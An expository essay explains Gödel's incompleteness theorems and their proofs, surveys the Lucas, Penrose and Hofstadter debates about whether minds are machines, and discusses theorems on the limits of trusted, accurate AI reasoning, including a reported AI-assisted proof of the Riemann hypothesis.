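# Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and claims about the limits of AI

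## What the theorem says and what it assumes

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is a result of mathematical logic about what a fixed set of axioms and rules can prove. Kurt Gödel's *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (1931) showed that the most comprehensive axiom systems of the day, given a mild consistency condition, can neither prove nor refute some statements about whole numbers. Adding more axioms still leaves such statements, as long as a computer can recognize the new axioms and they introduce no contradiction. Three years earlier, David Hilbert, the leading figure in the foundations of mathematics, had assumed that arithmetic had no such undecidable statements. Some philosophers have since used the theorem to argue against the idea of machine intelligence. Whether any such argument succeeds depends on details of the theorem that popular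 accounts tend to omit.

### Formal theories and programs

A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference, chosen so that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for addition and multiplication, plus induction: if 0 has some property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms, because there is one instance of induction for each property that its language can express, but a computer can check whether a sentence is one of them.

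"Computer" here means a Turing machine, the idealized computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite program and has no limit on memory or running time. Gödel had no such definition in 1931. According to Juliette Kennedy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, he doubted that anyone could define "finite computation" adequately, and only the Turing machine settled his doubts. Turing's definition let logicians state the theorem for all formal theories.

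If a program can check a theory's proofs, a program can also list its theorems. The listing program goes through all finite texts in order of length, checks each one, and prints the last line of every valid proof. It eventually prints every theorem and nothing else. Conversely, one can treat the output of any program that prints arithmetical sentences as axioms, and another program can list everything that follows from them. So a limit on formal theories is also a limit on what programs can print.

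A program that lists a theory's theorems does not always give a way to decide whether a given sentence is a theorem, because a sentence that has not appeared after a billion steps may still appear later. If the theory is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, one can decide by waiting until either the sentence or its negation appears. But some sets that a program can list have no decision program, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes this fact as the abstract essence of the first theorem. The theorems of PA form such a set, so PA cannot be complete.

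### The three assumptions

In its modern form the theorem reads:

> Let F be a consistent formal theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, Q. Then there is a sentence in the language of F that F neither proves nor refutes.

F is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Q consists of seven axioms about zero, successor ("the next number"), addition and multiplication, with no induction. It is too weak to prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y, though it proves the correct value of every sum of specific numbers. A theory in another vocabulary, such as the standard set theory ZFC, qualifies if Q can be translated into it.

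The theorem fails if any one of these assumptions is dropped. An inconsistent theory, for example, is trivially complete because every sentence follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, so the theory proves everything.

If a computer need not be able to recognize the axioms, we can take all the true sentences of arithmetic as axioms. The result is consistent, contains Q, and is complete, because for any sentence either it or its negation is true. It is not a formal theory, since no program can tell which sentences are axioms. Gödel's first, unpublished argument for incompleteness, which Kennedy reconstructs, explains why truth and provability differ. The language of arithmetic can define "provable in F" but not "true", because a definition of "true" would produce a version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). The provable sentences and the true ones are therefore different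 sets, so if F is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences, it fails to prove some true sentence. This argument does not identify such a sentence, but the 1931 proof constructs one.

The last assumption is that the system contains enough arithmetic. Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and gave a procedure that decides each of its sentences. Alfred Tarski found complete theories for Euclidean geometry and for the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. The language of Tarski's theory of the reals cannot define the whole numbers, so the theory does not include the arithmetic of Q. Some interesting formal systems are therefore complete, and Wolchover (2026) overstates the result in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* by writing that no formal system of mathematics can ever be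 complete.

### How the proof works

Gödel began by coding formulas as numbers. He gave each basic sign an odd number: 1 for "0", 3 for "f" (successor), 5 for "not", and so on. A string of signs with numbers n₁, n₂, n₃, … has the code 2^n₁ × 3^n₂ × 5^n₃ × …, using the primes in order. The string "f0", which denotes the number one, has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Since every whole number factors into primes in only one way, the string can be recovered from its code. A proof is a list of strings, and the same method gives it a code. Any scheme works as long as a computer can translate in both directions. The notation ⌜A⌝ stands for the code of A.

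Checking a proof is now a calculation with numbers. In 45 definitions, starting from divisibility, Gödel built up a relation Prf(x, y), which holds when x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y. F correctly proves or disproves every instance of this relation, because each instance is a finite computation. His 46th definition is provability, where Prov(y) means that *there is an* x such that Prf(x, y). If F proves A, then F also proves Prov(⌜A⌝), since the code of the proof serves as the x. But if F does not prove A, F may fail to prove ¬Prov(⌜A⌝), because that is a claim about all numbers and no finite check covers it.

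The next step is the diagonal construction. Let P(w) be the formula "F does not prove the sentence obtained by putting the number w into the formula with code w". P has a code of its own, p. Put p into P, and call the resulting sentence G(F), the Gödel sentence of F. It states that a certain sentence is unprovable, namely the one obtained by putting p into the formula with code p. But that sentence is G(F). So F proves the equivalence

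G(F) ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G(F)⌝).

Many expositions paraphrase G(F) as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against taking this too literally, because G(F) and the statement that G(F) is not provable are guaranteed only to have the same truth value, not the same meaning. Written out, G(F) is a long but ordinary statement of number theory that no number passes a certain computable test.

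Suppose F proved G(F). Then F would also prove Prov(⌜G(F)⌝), by the fact about provability just given. F would then prove the negation of G(F) by the equivalence, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, a consistent F does not prove G(F).

It follows that G(F) is true if F is consistent. If G(F) were false, some number would pass the test, and that number would encode an actual proof of G(F) in F, which a consistent F does not have. The argument does not establish that F is consistent.

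G(F) is undecided only if F also does not refute it, and Gödel needed more than consistency to show this. Suppose F proves ¬G(F), which amounts to "some number is the code of a proof of G(F)". No number is such a code, and F proves this for 0, 1, 2, and so on. F would then prove that some number has a property while also proving, of each particular number, that it lacks the property. This is odd but not a contradiction, since no single proof can combine the infinitely many separate refutations. Gödel excluded the case by assuming that F is ω-consistent, which means that F never proves both that some number has a property and, of each particular number, that it lacks it.

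J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency alone is enough, by changing the sentence. F proves that Rosser's sentence R is equivalent to "for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code". Suppose F is consistent and proves R, by a proof with code n. Then none of the finitely many numbers below n is the code of a proof of ¬R, and F can verify this case by case. So F proves that R has a proof and that no proof of ¬R has a smaller code. This amounts to ¬R, so F is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that F is consistent and proves ¬R, by a proof with code m. Then no number up to m is the code of a proof of R, and F can verify that as well. So F proves that any proof of R has a code larger than m, and therefore larger than that of a proof of ¬R. This is the condition that R states, so F also proves R and is again inconsistent.

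### The second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let Con(F) be the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), which expresses in arithmetic that F is consistent. The reasoning that shows a consistent F cannot prove G(F) is elementary reasoning about codes, and a theory with somewhat more arithmetic than Q (a limited form of induction will do) can carry it out. So F itself proves

Con(F) → G(F).

If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G(F) in one more logical step, but a consistent F does not prove G(F). This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent formal theory F with enough arithmetic does not prove Con(F).

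F proves "If F is consistent, then G(F)", just as it proves 2 + 2 = 4. It also proves the converse, so "F is consistent" and G(F) are equivalent within F. Someone who reasons "F is consistent, therefore G(F) is true" is using an inference that is available in F, but F, if consistent, cannot prove the premise.

The second theorem is more delicate than the first because it depends on how one expresses consistency. F does prove its own "consistency" if one defines it using Rosser's notion of proof, which counts a proof only when no smaller refutation exists. The theorem applies to the natural definition, and logicians have worked hard to specify what makes a definition natural.

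F is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. No single sentence of F can express F's soundness, because truth in arithmetic is not definable in arithmetic. But for each sentence S, one can write the claim Prov(⌜S⌝) → S, or "if F proves S, then S". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that F proves this claim only when F also proves S.

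Löb's theorem follows quickly from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose F proves Prov(⌜S⌝) → S. Then F + ¬S proves that F does not prove S. F fails to prove S exactly when F + ¬S is consistent, and F proves this equivalence. So F + ¬S proves its own consistency, and by the second theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding ¬S to F yields a contradiction, F proves S. Conversely, putting 0 = 1 in place of S in Löb's theorem gives the second theorem.

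### A theory that is consistent and wrong

A sound theory is always consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent theory is not always sound. Assume that PA is consistent, and let T be PA with one new axiom, ¬Con(PA). T is consistent by the second incompleteness theorem, but it is not sound, because the new axiom is false.

Let T be PA with the negation of Con(PA) added as an axiom. T is consistent, since otherwise PA would prove Con(PA), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the added axiom is false, because it states that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and no number does. T proves that such a number exists, and it also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code such a proof. T is therefore consistent but not ω-consistent. Gödel pointed out in 1931 that adding the negation of his undecidable sentence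 as an axiom also gives a theory of this kind.

Since T contains all the axioms of PA, any proof of 0 = 1 in PA is also a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and T proves this. T therefore proves ¬Con(T), although T is consistent. Because G(T) and Con(T) are equivalent within T, T also refutes G(T), its own Gödel sentence, even though G(T) is true. Gödel needed his stronger assumption to exclude such cases. Because T is consistent, it still neither proves nor refutes its Rosser sentence.

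No contradiction can be deduced from T's axioms, but one of them is a false statement about whole numbers. A theory's consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that its axioms are true.

### Misreadings

Torkel Franzén's *Gödel's Theorem* (2005) is a book about what people wrongly take the theorem to show. In his earlier web pages, *Gödel on the net*, he reported that people appealed to the theorem in newsgroups on politics, religion and hip-hop, and that most of these appeals were somewhere between nonsensical and technically inaccurate.

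"Unprovable" always means unprovable in a given theory. The most common mistake is to read "true but unprovable" as "true, and beyond all proof". PA does not prove G(PA), but PA with Con(PA) as an added axiom proves it in one step. Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero, is a less contrived example. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove it, so it is known to be true even though it is unprovable in PA. In *true but not provable*, Franzen (2000) considered whether a sentence might be unprovable in an absolute sense, by any means whatever, and thought the natural reply was to ask what that is supposed to mean.

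However, the stronger theory has its own Gödel sentence, so the process never finishes. ZFC is also strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, so proving an arithmetical truth that ZFC leaves open would take axioms that mathematicians do not now routinely accept. This limits present methods, but the theorem does not make the limit permanent.

Another mistake is to conflate different kinds of undecidability. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel's Proof Works* (2020) lists the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets, and the halting problem as examples of what Gödel foretold. But a Gödel sentence is true if its theory is consistent, whereas the independence of the continuum hypothesis from ZFC is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is undecidable in another sense, because no single program answers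 all of its infinitely many instances.

Richard Zach, a logician who reviewed Franzén's book, singles out a subtler error. One can extend PA consistently by adding either Con(PA) or ¬Con(PA), but the second extension, the theory T, is false of the whole numbers. Some readers see two consistent extensions and wrongly infer a "postmodern condition" in which rival systems of mathematics coexist with no reason to prefer one to another.

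Finally, the theorem does not cover everything that people call a system. Franzén's examples include the claim that the Bible must be either inconsistent or incomplete, but the Bible is not a formal theory of arithmetic. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking made the more respectable claim that a final theory of physics is impossible because it would contain enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. Franzén replied that the theorem would then show only that the theory's arithmetic is incomplete, and would leave open whether its description of the physical world is complete. Zach agrees with the reply but finds it too quick. He thinks someone first has to say what counts as a physical statement and which physical statements a complete theory would have to prove, and that the theorem may well turn out to be relevant after that.

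## The argument that no machine can match a mathematician

Alan Turing considered what Gödel's theorem and his own results mean for intelligent machines before philosophers began arguing about it in print. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He added that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that does not claim to be infallible.

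No program can correctly say, for every program P, whether P halts if it can't take back an answer. A program that can take back its answers can end up right about every P. It first outputs "P never halts", then runs P, and switches to "P halts" if P stops. It switches at most once, but an observer can't tell whether "P never halts" is its final answer. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold both studied programs of this kind in 1965. The "never halts" sentences on which the program settles are not the theorems of any formal theory, because no program can list exactly those sentences without ever retracting one. Gödel's theorem therefore does not apply to them as it does to the theorems of PA.

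Turing (1950) returned to the subject under the heading "The Mathematical Objection", in the paper that introduced the imitation game. Suppose we ask a machine, "Will the machine with this description ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" For some descriptions, it will answer wrongly or not at all. Turing accepted this but replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, while others may be cleverer still.

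At a discussion in Manchester, recorded in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing's colleague Max Newman told the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi that a machine can construct a Gödel sentence too, because the construction follows a definite rule. Newman thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that the theorem refuted mechanism, the thesis that the mathematical output of an idealized human mind is the output of some Turing machine. His argument, from Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, runs roughly as follows:

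1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic is a concrete instance of a formal theory F, and the sentences it can produce are the theorems of F.
2. If the machine is to be a model of the mind, F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F).
4. We can see that G(F) is true.
5. The mind can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

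The argument does not depend on which machine we start with, so Lucas concluded that no machine can match a mathematician. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, looked back on the paper and explained why he had not used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies to machines directly. He chose Gödel's theorem because it also provides a sentence that is true but that the machine cannot prove.

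Lucas offered a way to answer any machine the mechanist names with a sentence that the machine cannot produce. He did not claim that minds are better than machines overall. If the mechanist adds the sentence to the machine, the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Adding a rule that generates infinitely many Gödel sentences also results in a machine with a Gödel sentence of its own.

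Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, replied in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that people can't keep adding Gödel sentences forever either. After infinitely many additions, they have to start again from the combined result, and then again after infinitely many of those rounds. Keeping track requires names for larger and larger infinite stages. No single rule supplies all the names, so at some point a person will not see how to go on.

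According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Boyer (1983) also objected that any actual person produces only finitely many sentences in a lifetime, and a machine could store them all. Lucas answered that the question is what a mind could do, not what it has done by the time of death. This seems a fair answer, but it makes the argument about an idealized mind with unlimited time, and we can't settle what such a mind can "see" by looking at what real mathematicians do.

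#### Do we see that the Gödel sentence is true?

Most logicians regard Putnam's objection as decisive. He published it in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, and raised it with Lucas in conversation before Lucas's paper appeared. Suppose a Turing machine T proves exactly the mathematical statements that I can prove. I can prove that if T is consistent, then G(T) is true, but T proves this too. To outdo T by proving G(T), I would have to prove that T is consistent, and if T is very complicated, there is no reason to think that I can.

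One of Lucas's replies was that a consistency proof can come from outside the theory, as when Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936. But Gentzen used a principle of induction that PA cannot prove. If Lucas accepts that principle, the theory that is supposed to match him has to include it. He then needs to establish the Gödel sentence of this larger theory, which Gentzen's proof does not help him do.

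He also argued that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all. Even if so, the assumption might be false, and a machine could be built to make the same assumption about itself. (What happens to a machine that does so is a question for the second incompleteness theorem.)

A third reply shifts the burden to the mechanist, who proposed the machine as a model of the mind and so can be asked whether it is consistent. If the mechanist says no, Lucas rejects the model. If the mechanist says yes, Lucas takes the mechanist's word and concludes that G(T) is true. This works well as a debating move, but it gives Lucas information that T lacks. If T were given the same information as a new axiom, it could prove G(T) too. The difference between Lucas and T comes from the mechanist's testimony, so it doesn't show whether Lucas is a machine.

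#### Are we consistent?

A mechanist may also say that human beings are inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem does not restrict an inconsistent theory, which proves every statement. Good mathematicians have believed contradictory axioms. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on a set of axioms and noticed nothing wrong with the derivations he published, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from those axioms.

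Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but said that "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies." When someone points out that two of our beliefs conflict, we give up one. He thought an inconsistent machine would keep affirming both and end up asserting anything at all, which people don't do.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two ways around this. The machine might use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. Or the contradiction might be so hard to derive that nobody ever finds it. A simpler answer is that a machine can correct mistakes too. A program can check its earlier output, find a conflict and withdraw a claim. Lucas's contrast holds between a person and a program that prints theorems and never rechecks them, but the mechanist need not defend that sort of program. Once we count only the claims that survive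 correction, as with the program that revises its answers about halting, the first premise becomes doubtful, because those claims need not be the theorems of any formal theory.

#### Which machine am I?

Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that a person may be a Turing machine without knowing which one. Writing down G(F) requires an exact specification of F, but the specification of a human mathematician, if there is one, might be too long or obscure for any human to grasp. At most, then, Lucas has shown that either no formal theory captures human arithmetic, or one does and we can't comprehend its axioms. William Reinhardt later proved that the second possibility is consistent with natural axioms about what a mind can prove.

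Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help to construct the sentence. That is true, and as Newman had observed, the construction is mechanical once someone supplies the specification. But computers can help only with writing G(F) down. Suppose someone handed me a billion lines of code and told me, correctly, that they describe my mathematical abilities. Even if a computer printed the Gödel sentence for me, I would not know whether the code was consistent, and so I would not know whether the sentence was true.

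#### Whiteley's sentence

C. H. Whiteley, in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), objected to settling the issue by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", though he did not defend mechanism. His counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he is saying that he cannot consistently do so. If he is consistent, he therefore cannot assert it, which makes it true. Everyone else can assert it without difficulty. Lucas thus has a limitation much like the machine's, but nobody would conclude that other people have a kind of mind he lacks.

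The parallel is imperfect because G(F) is a statement about whole numbers, while Whiteley's sentence is about what a particular person can assert and refers to itself directly, as the liar paradox does. One can reasonably doubt that it makes a definite claim. Hofstadter later sided with Whiteley, and Martin and Engleman (1990) sided with Lucas. Even without the sentence, Whiteley's objection to the form of the argument stands. Being unable to assert one sentence constructed from your own specification is a very narrow limitation. To conclude anything from it about minds in general, Lucas has to show that people have no limitation of the same kind, and Turing had said that this step was missing.

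### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), the logician Peter Koellner uses an example to consider how hard it is to see whether a theory is consistent. He adds the Riemann hypothesis, R, to PA as an axiom. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes the hypothesis as a claim from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. Georg Kreisel showed that it can be restated as the claim that every whole number passes a certain computable test.

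Jeffrey Lagarias found an especially simple test in 2002. For a whole number n, let H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n,

(sum of the divisors of n) ≤ H + e^H × ln H.

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3, so the inequality narrowly holds.

If R is false, then some number fails the test, and PA can verify the failure by calculation, so PA + R is inconsistent. If R is true, then PA + R is sound (assuming PA is), and therefore consistent. So PA + R is consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was open when Koellner published this in 2018, so nobody knew whether this easily described theory was consistent.

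The example is now out of date. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found working with the company's AI model Claude. He published it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the proof runs to 17 million lines (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). According to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026), all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checkers had accepted it. We therefore know that PA + R is consistent.

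Koellner's general point still holds, because he chose R only as an example. If S is the sentence that a given program never halts, then by the same reasoning PA + S is consistent exactly when S is true. Someone who could judge the consistency of every formal theory could therefore determine whether each program halts. Logicians call a hypothetical source of such answers an oracle, and no Turing machine can give them all. If Lucas assumes that the idealized mind has this ability, he has assumed that the mind is not a machine and no longer needs Gödel's theorem. The 2026 proof settled one sentence of this form, but infinitely many remain, and no program can settle them all.

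Lucas could say that he only needs to judge theories that might be models of a human mathematician. But such a theory would have to prove everything that mathematicians can prove, which now includes the Riemann hypothesis. It would be much harder to assess than PA + R.

How people learned that PA + R is consistent is also awkward for anyone who sees this knowledge as a special human insight. A person and an AI model found the proof together, and confidence in it comes largely from programs that checked it. This does not refute Lucas, who needs only one sentence for each machine that the machine cannot produce. But a machine did help to answer the standard example of a consistency question that had been too hard for everyone.

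### Penrose's first argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a more careful version in chapters 2 and 3 of *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later version uses programs instead of formal theories, so it is short enough to give in full.

Suppose we list all the computations that take one whole number as input, and let C_q(n) be the qth computation applied to n. Let A be a procedure that takes q and n and halts if it establishes that C_q(n) never halts. We assume that A is sound, so that if A(q, n) halts, then C_q(n) runs forever. A may miss some computations that never halt.

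A(n, n) is a computation on the single number n, so it appears somewhere in the list, say as C_k(n). When n = k, A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation. If this computation halted, the soundness of A would mean that it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so it never halts. We have therefore established that C_k(k) runs forever, but A cannot establish this, because A(k, k) never halts.

Anyone who knows that A is sound therefore knows something that A cannot establish. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to ascertain truth. Koellner points out that this is correct, and that it is essentially Gödel's earlier conditional claim that if we can prove a theory is sound, we can prove more than the theory does. The mechanist can accept this and still hold that mathematicians use an algorithm that is sound but not knowably so, or one that is slightly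 unsound.

Penrose spent most of chapter 3 trying to rule out these possibilities. He argued that natural selection was unlikely to have given our ancestors an unknowable algorithm for advanced mathematics, since they had no use for it. He also argued that mathematicians' errors matter little, because mathematicians can recognize and correct them, and that only what they hold to be unassailably true after due care counts. These arguments rest on plausibility and on how mathematicians behave, so they do not have the certainty of a theorem.

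The journal *Psyche* published a symposium on the book in 1995. The logician Solomon Feferman found technical errors in Penrose's treatment of the incompleteness theorems, several of them involving the differences between consistency, soundness and the conditions in between. Penrose conceded some of the errors but maintained that his argument did not depend on them. Feferman also objected more broadly that mathematicians find proofs through trial and error, analogy and experience, rather than by working through the consequences of a fixed set of axioms. He thought formal theories describe at best the finished product. If so, the limits of formal theories have little to do with how a mathematician's mind works, whether or not that mind is mechanical.

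Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, based his objection on how a machine would do mathematics. A program able to do mathematics at a human level, he argued, would reach its conclusions by fallible methods, and we would have no reason to expect even its most confident conclusions to be consistent with one another. The program would run on a computer that follows exact rules, but those rules govern how data is manipulated and are not axioms the program "believes", so we could describe the hardware without error even if the machine made mistakes about numbers. The Riemann proof fits this picture fairly well, since Claude is a language model that makes mathematical mistakes, and Lean rejects the faulty steps.

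### From mathematics to physics

Penrose accepts that the brain obeys the laws of physics. If a computer could simulate all those laws, it could simulate a mathematician, so Penrose needs a physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not provide one. Between measurements, a quantum state evolves by an equation that a computer can solve as accurately as we like. The outcome of a measurement is random, with probabilities that a computer can also calculate, and random numbers do not let a machine solve the halting problem. Penrose therefore proposed that quantum states collapse by themselves through an effect of gravity, and that a future theory will show this collapse to be non-computable. With the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff he developed this into orchestrated objective reduction (Orch-OR), which holds that the collapses occur in microtubules, tiny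 protein tubes inside neurons, and produce moments of consciousness. In 2021 a team working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy looked for the faint radiation that a simple model of gravitational collapse predicts. They found too little for that model to be right, though Penrose's own version need not predict the radiation. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats given a drug that stabilizes microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under anesthesia. That is some evidence that microtubules play a part in anesthesia, but it does not show that they sustain the kind of quantum states Orch-OR requires. Neither experiment tested whether the collapse is non-computable, as the argument from Gödel requires.

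### Hofstadter's strange loops

Hofstadter drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same proof. Through Gödel's coding, a theory whose axioms are only about numbers contains sentences about itself. So self-reference can arise in a system that consists entirely of rigid rules.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and again in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), Hofstadter proposed that a self arises in a brain in a comparable way. Individual neurons follow physical laws and represent nothing about the person, but large patterns of their activity represent things such as dogs, other people and, eventually, the creature whose brain it is. That last pattern influences what the creature does, and the creature's actions change the pattern. Hofstadter called this structure a strange loop, in which moving up through the levels of a system leads back to the starting point. On this view the "I" is such a loop and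 could in principle exist in a machine.

He also used Gödel's proof to explain how a high-level description can be the useful one. To explain why PA never proves G(PA), we could check each of its derivations and see that none ends in that sentence, but we would never finish. The short explanation relies on what the sentence means under the coding. Similarly, Hofstadter thought, we explain why someone went to the dentist by mentioning a toothache and a wish to get rid of it, even though an account in terms of neurons could be complete.

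This is an analogy, and the incompleteness theorem does not prove it. PA contains sentences about its own proofs, but nobody supposes that PA has a self, so a self must require more than self-reference. Hofstadter answers that the loop has to belong to a system that perceives the world and sorts what it perceives into categories. That is a claim about minds, and it would need support from psychology and neuroscience.

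## What can be known about a machine that reasons correctly

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas and Penrose. In his Gibbs Lecture at Brown University on December 26, 1951, he argued that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that no human proof can reach. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact" but did not claim to have established either half.

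### Gödel's disjunction

The argument involves three sets of sentences. F is the set of theorems of some formal theory, T the set of true sentences, and K the set of absolutely provable sentences, meaning those an idealized human mind can prove by any means. A premise is that every sentence in K is true, because an argument for a falsehood is not a proof.

Suppose we can prove that F is sound. A sound theory is consistent, so we can also prove Con(F), and Con(F) is therefore in K. By the second incompleteness theorem, it is not in F. This gives Gödel's conditional claim:

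> If "F is sound" is absolutely provable, then K contains a sentence that F does not.

For example, second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of numbers to PA, proves Con(PA). Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on. Someone who can see that all these theories are sound can prove more than any one of them. The claim that K goes beyond a formal theory covers only theories that we can prove sound. Gödel left open the possibility that the theorems of some theory F* are exactly the sentences in K. We could then prove each theorem of F* individually, but not that all of them are true.

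If there is such an F*, it is sound, because K contains only truths. By the first incompleteness theorem, F* then lacks some true sentence S, and so K lacks S too. The negation of S is false, so it is not in K either. The disjunction follows:

Either no formal theory has exactly the sentences in K as its theorems, or some true sentence of arithmetic is absolutely undecidable, meaning no human mind could prove or refute it by any means.

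Both halves could be true. Gödel believed the first and rejected the second, since he thought human reason could in principle settle every mathematical question. According to Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, he thought that proving the first half required solving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. With such a solution, he told the logician Hao Wang, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine."

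Gödel also thought each half counted against materialism. If no machine matches the mind, the mind is more than the brain, which looks like a finite machine. If there are absolutely undecidable truths, mathematics is not a human creation, because creators know all the properties of what they create. The claim about creators is doubtful, since a programmer can write a program without being able to tell whether it ever halts.

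### A program that an AI system cannot verify

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, applied the same reasoning to AI. They consider a system that either answers a question or abstains, and define three properties:

- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. If it answers at random, every answer that it has some chance of giving must be right.
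- A group of people *trusts* the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system is *human-level* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the simplest case, A is a deterministic system that judges whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they halt on every input. A itself always halts, with an answer or with "don't know". Now write a program P that does the following:

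1. Run A on the code of P.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A output "well-behaved", P would loop and the output would be wrong. An accurate A therefore doesn't output this, so P stops, which makes it well-behaved. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that P is well-behaved, but A cannot output that answer.

The full proof doesn't need A to halt or to be deterministic. It constructs a program that takes two inputs, a program Q and a record of a possible run of A on Q. If the record is genuine and ends with "well-behaved", the program runs Q on the same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, this program always halts. But if A called it well-behaved, then the program, given its own code and the record of that run, would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which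 is impossible. The paper states that no A can call the program well-behaved, but this also requires A to be accurate, because an inaccurate A could call it well-behaved, and the program would then call itself forever without returning anything.

The limit also applies to finite problems that A could solve by brute force. For any number of steps N, there is a program that does not halt within N steps if A is accurate. People who trust A can prove this briefly, but A can't report it without running for nearly N steps itself.

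These results depend heavily on their definitions. A system that gives one wrong answer in a billion does not count as accurate, even if it makes far fewer mistakes than any person. To count as human-level, a system must be able to solve every problem that any human can solve, a standard no individual mathematician would meet.

The definition of trust matters even more. The short proof about P establishes only that *if* A is accurate, then P halts, and A may be able to prove that too. To conclude that P halts, people add the premise that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this premise to rest on either a proof or a good test record. A test record gives people good evidence that P halts, but not a proof in the usual sense. If they can prove that A is accurate, Gödel's conditional claim applies, and they can prove more than A can for the same reason that second-order arithmetic proves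 more than PA.

A cannot simply assume that it is accurate, because if it concluded from this that P is well-behaved and gave that answer, P would loop. But a different AI system could assume that A is accurate and answer correctly, just as people do. If P consulted a particular mathematician instead of A, that mathematician couldn't give the right answer. The theorem therefore distinguishes A from any other reasoner, human or machine, that assumes A is accurate. The paper explicitly makes no claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

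Letting the system express uncertainty does not avoid the limit. The conference version, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), also covers "calibrated" systems, which answer "halts" with some probability p. Whenever p is above zero, the program's real chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The new program runs A on the program's own code many times to estimate whether p is above one half. If it is, the program loops, and if not, it stops. The program therefore has at most a 1% chance of halting if p is above one half, and at least a 99% chance if p is between zero and one half. If p is exactly one half, the estimate probably never finishes, so the program probably never halts. None of these chances is within 0.25 of p, so p must be zero. This means A never answers "halts", although the program almost certainly halts.

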